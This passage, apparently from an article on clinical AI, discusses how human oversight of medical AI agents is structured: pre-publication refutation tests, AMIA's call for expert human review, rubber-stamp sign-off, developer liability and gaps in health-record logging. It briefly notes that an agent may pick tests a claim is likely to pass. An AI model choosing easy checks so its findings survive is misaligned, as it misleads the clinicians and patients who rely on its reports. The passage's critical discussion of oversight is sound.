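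A third group, which includes Fa and Culjak, would require the agent to try to refute a claim before it is published. This does not depend on an alert reviewer, and anyone can later check which tests the agent ran. But the agent may choose tests that the claim is likely to pass, and a confounded claim can survive even well-chosen ones. AMIA also objects to leaving review to machines and wants people to review a system's explanations and documentation, "not exclusively a secondary AI".

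These positions come from research teams and associations and do not show what most clinicians think. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports that 81% of physicians in a 2026 AMA survey said they used AI at work, about double the 2023 figure. Many of the physicians who use AI may still have decisions they would refuse to hand over to it.

### Approval in name only

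Some critics argue that requiring human oversight can shift blame without improving decisions. Suppose a clinician signs off on the dietitian subgroup after reading a one-page summary. If the finding proves false, the hospital can blame the clinician, who never saw the abandoned analyses and had no realistic way to find the error. Xu and colleagues add that an agent's mistakes can compound over several steps before anyone intervenes.

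AMIA takes much of this criticism seriously and argues that a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard only if that person has relevant expertise and the power to change something at the right point. It quotes the researcher R. van Voorst, who calls it unrealistic to expect caregivers to fully understand algorithms, even though their oversight is what allows people to call the AI "ethical". AMIA proposes involving people in designing a tool, using it with patients, approving it for use and monitoring it afterwards.

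The best defense of sign-off is that someone has to be answerable for the decision. A person whose name is on it has a reason to look carefully and can refuse to sign, and accountability seems to affect automation bias. AMIA also wants accountable people, so it disagrees with the defenders of sign-off mainly about what the signer needs. Research has done little to settle this disagreement, because studies of medical agents assess clinician oversight less consistently than they assess accuracy, according to a review by Fan and colleagues.

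Another response is to hold the developer liable when no doctor reviews the output. The AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component* describes such a policy for autonomous systems. IDx, a company whose test diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist, supports the policy. It suits a diagnosis that one company's product gives to one patient. It would be much harder to apply to a false subgroup that reached the patient through a paper, a guideline and another company's software.

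*AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AMA has since gone further and now holds that human oversight cannot make up for poor design or missing evidence. An association's policy does not bind a court, so Yesil overstates its effect in concluding that a physician's approval no longer shields hospitals from liability. More usefully, Yesil warns that many clinical AI tools read health records through a shared account, so the hospital cannot show which person used the tool or what they saw. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the person who approved a finding had a fair chance to notice that it was wrong.
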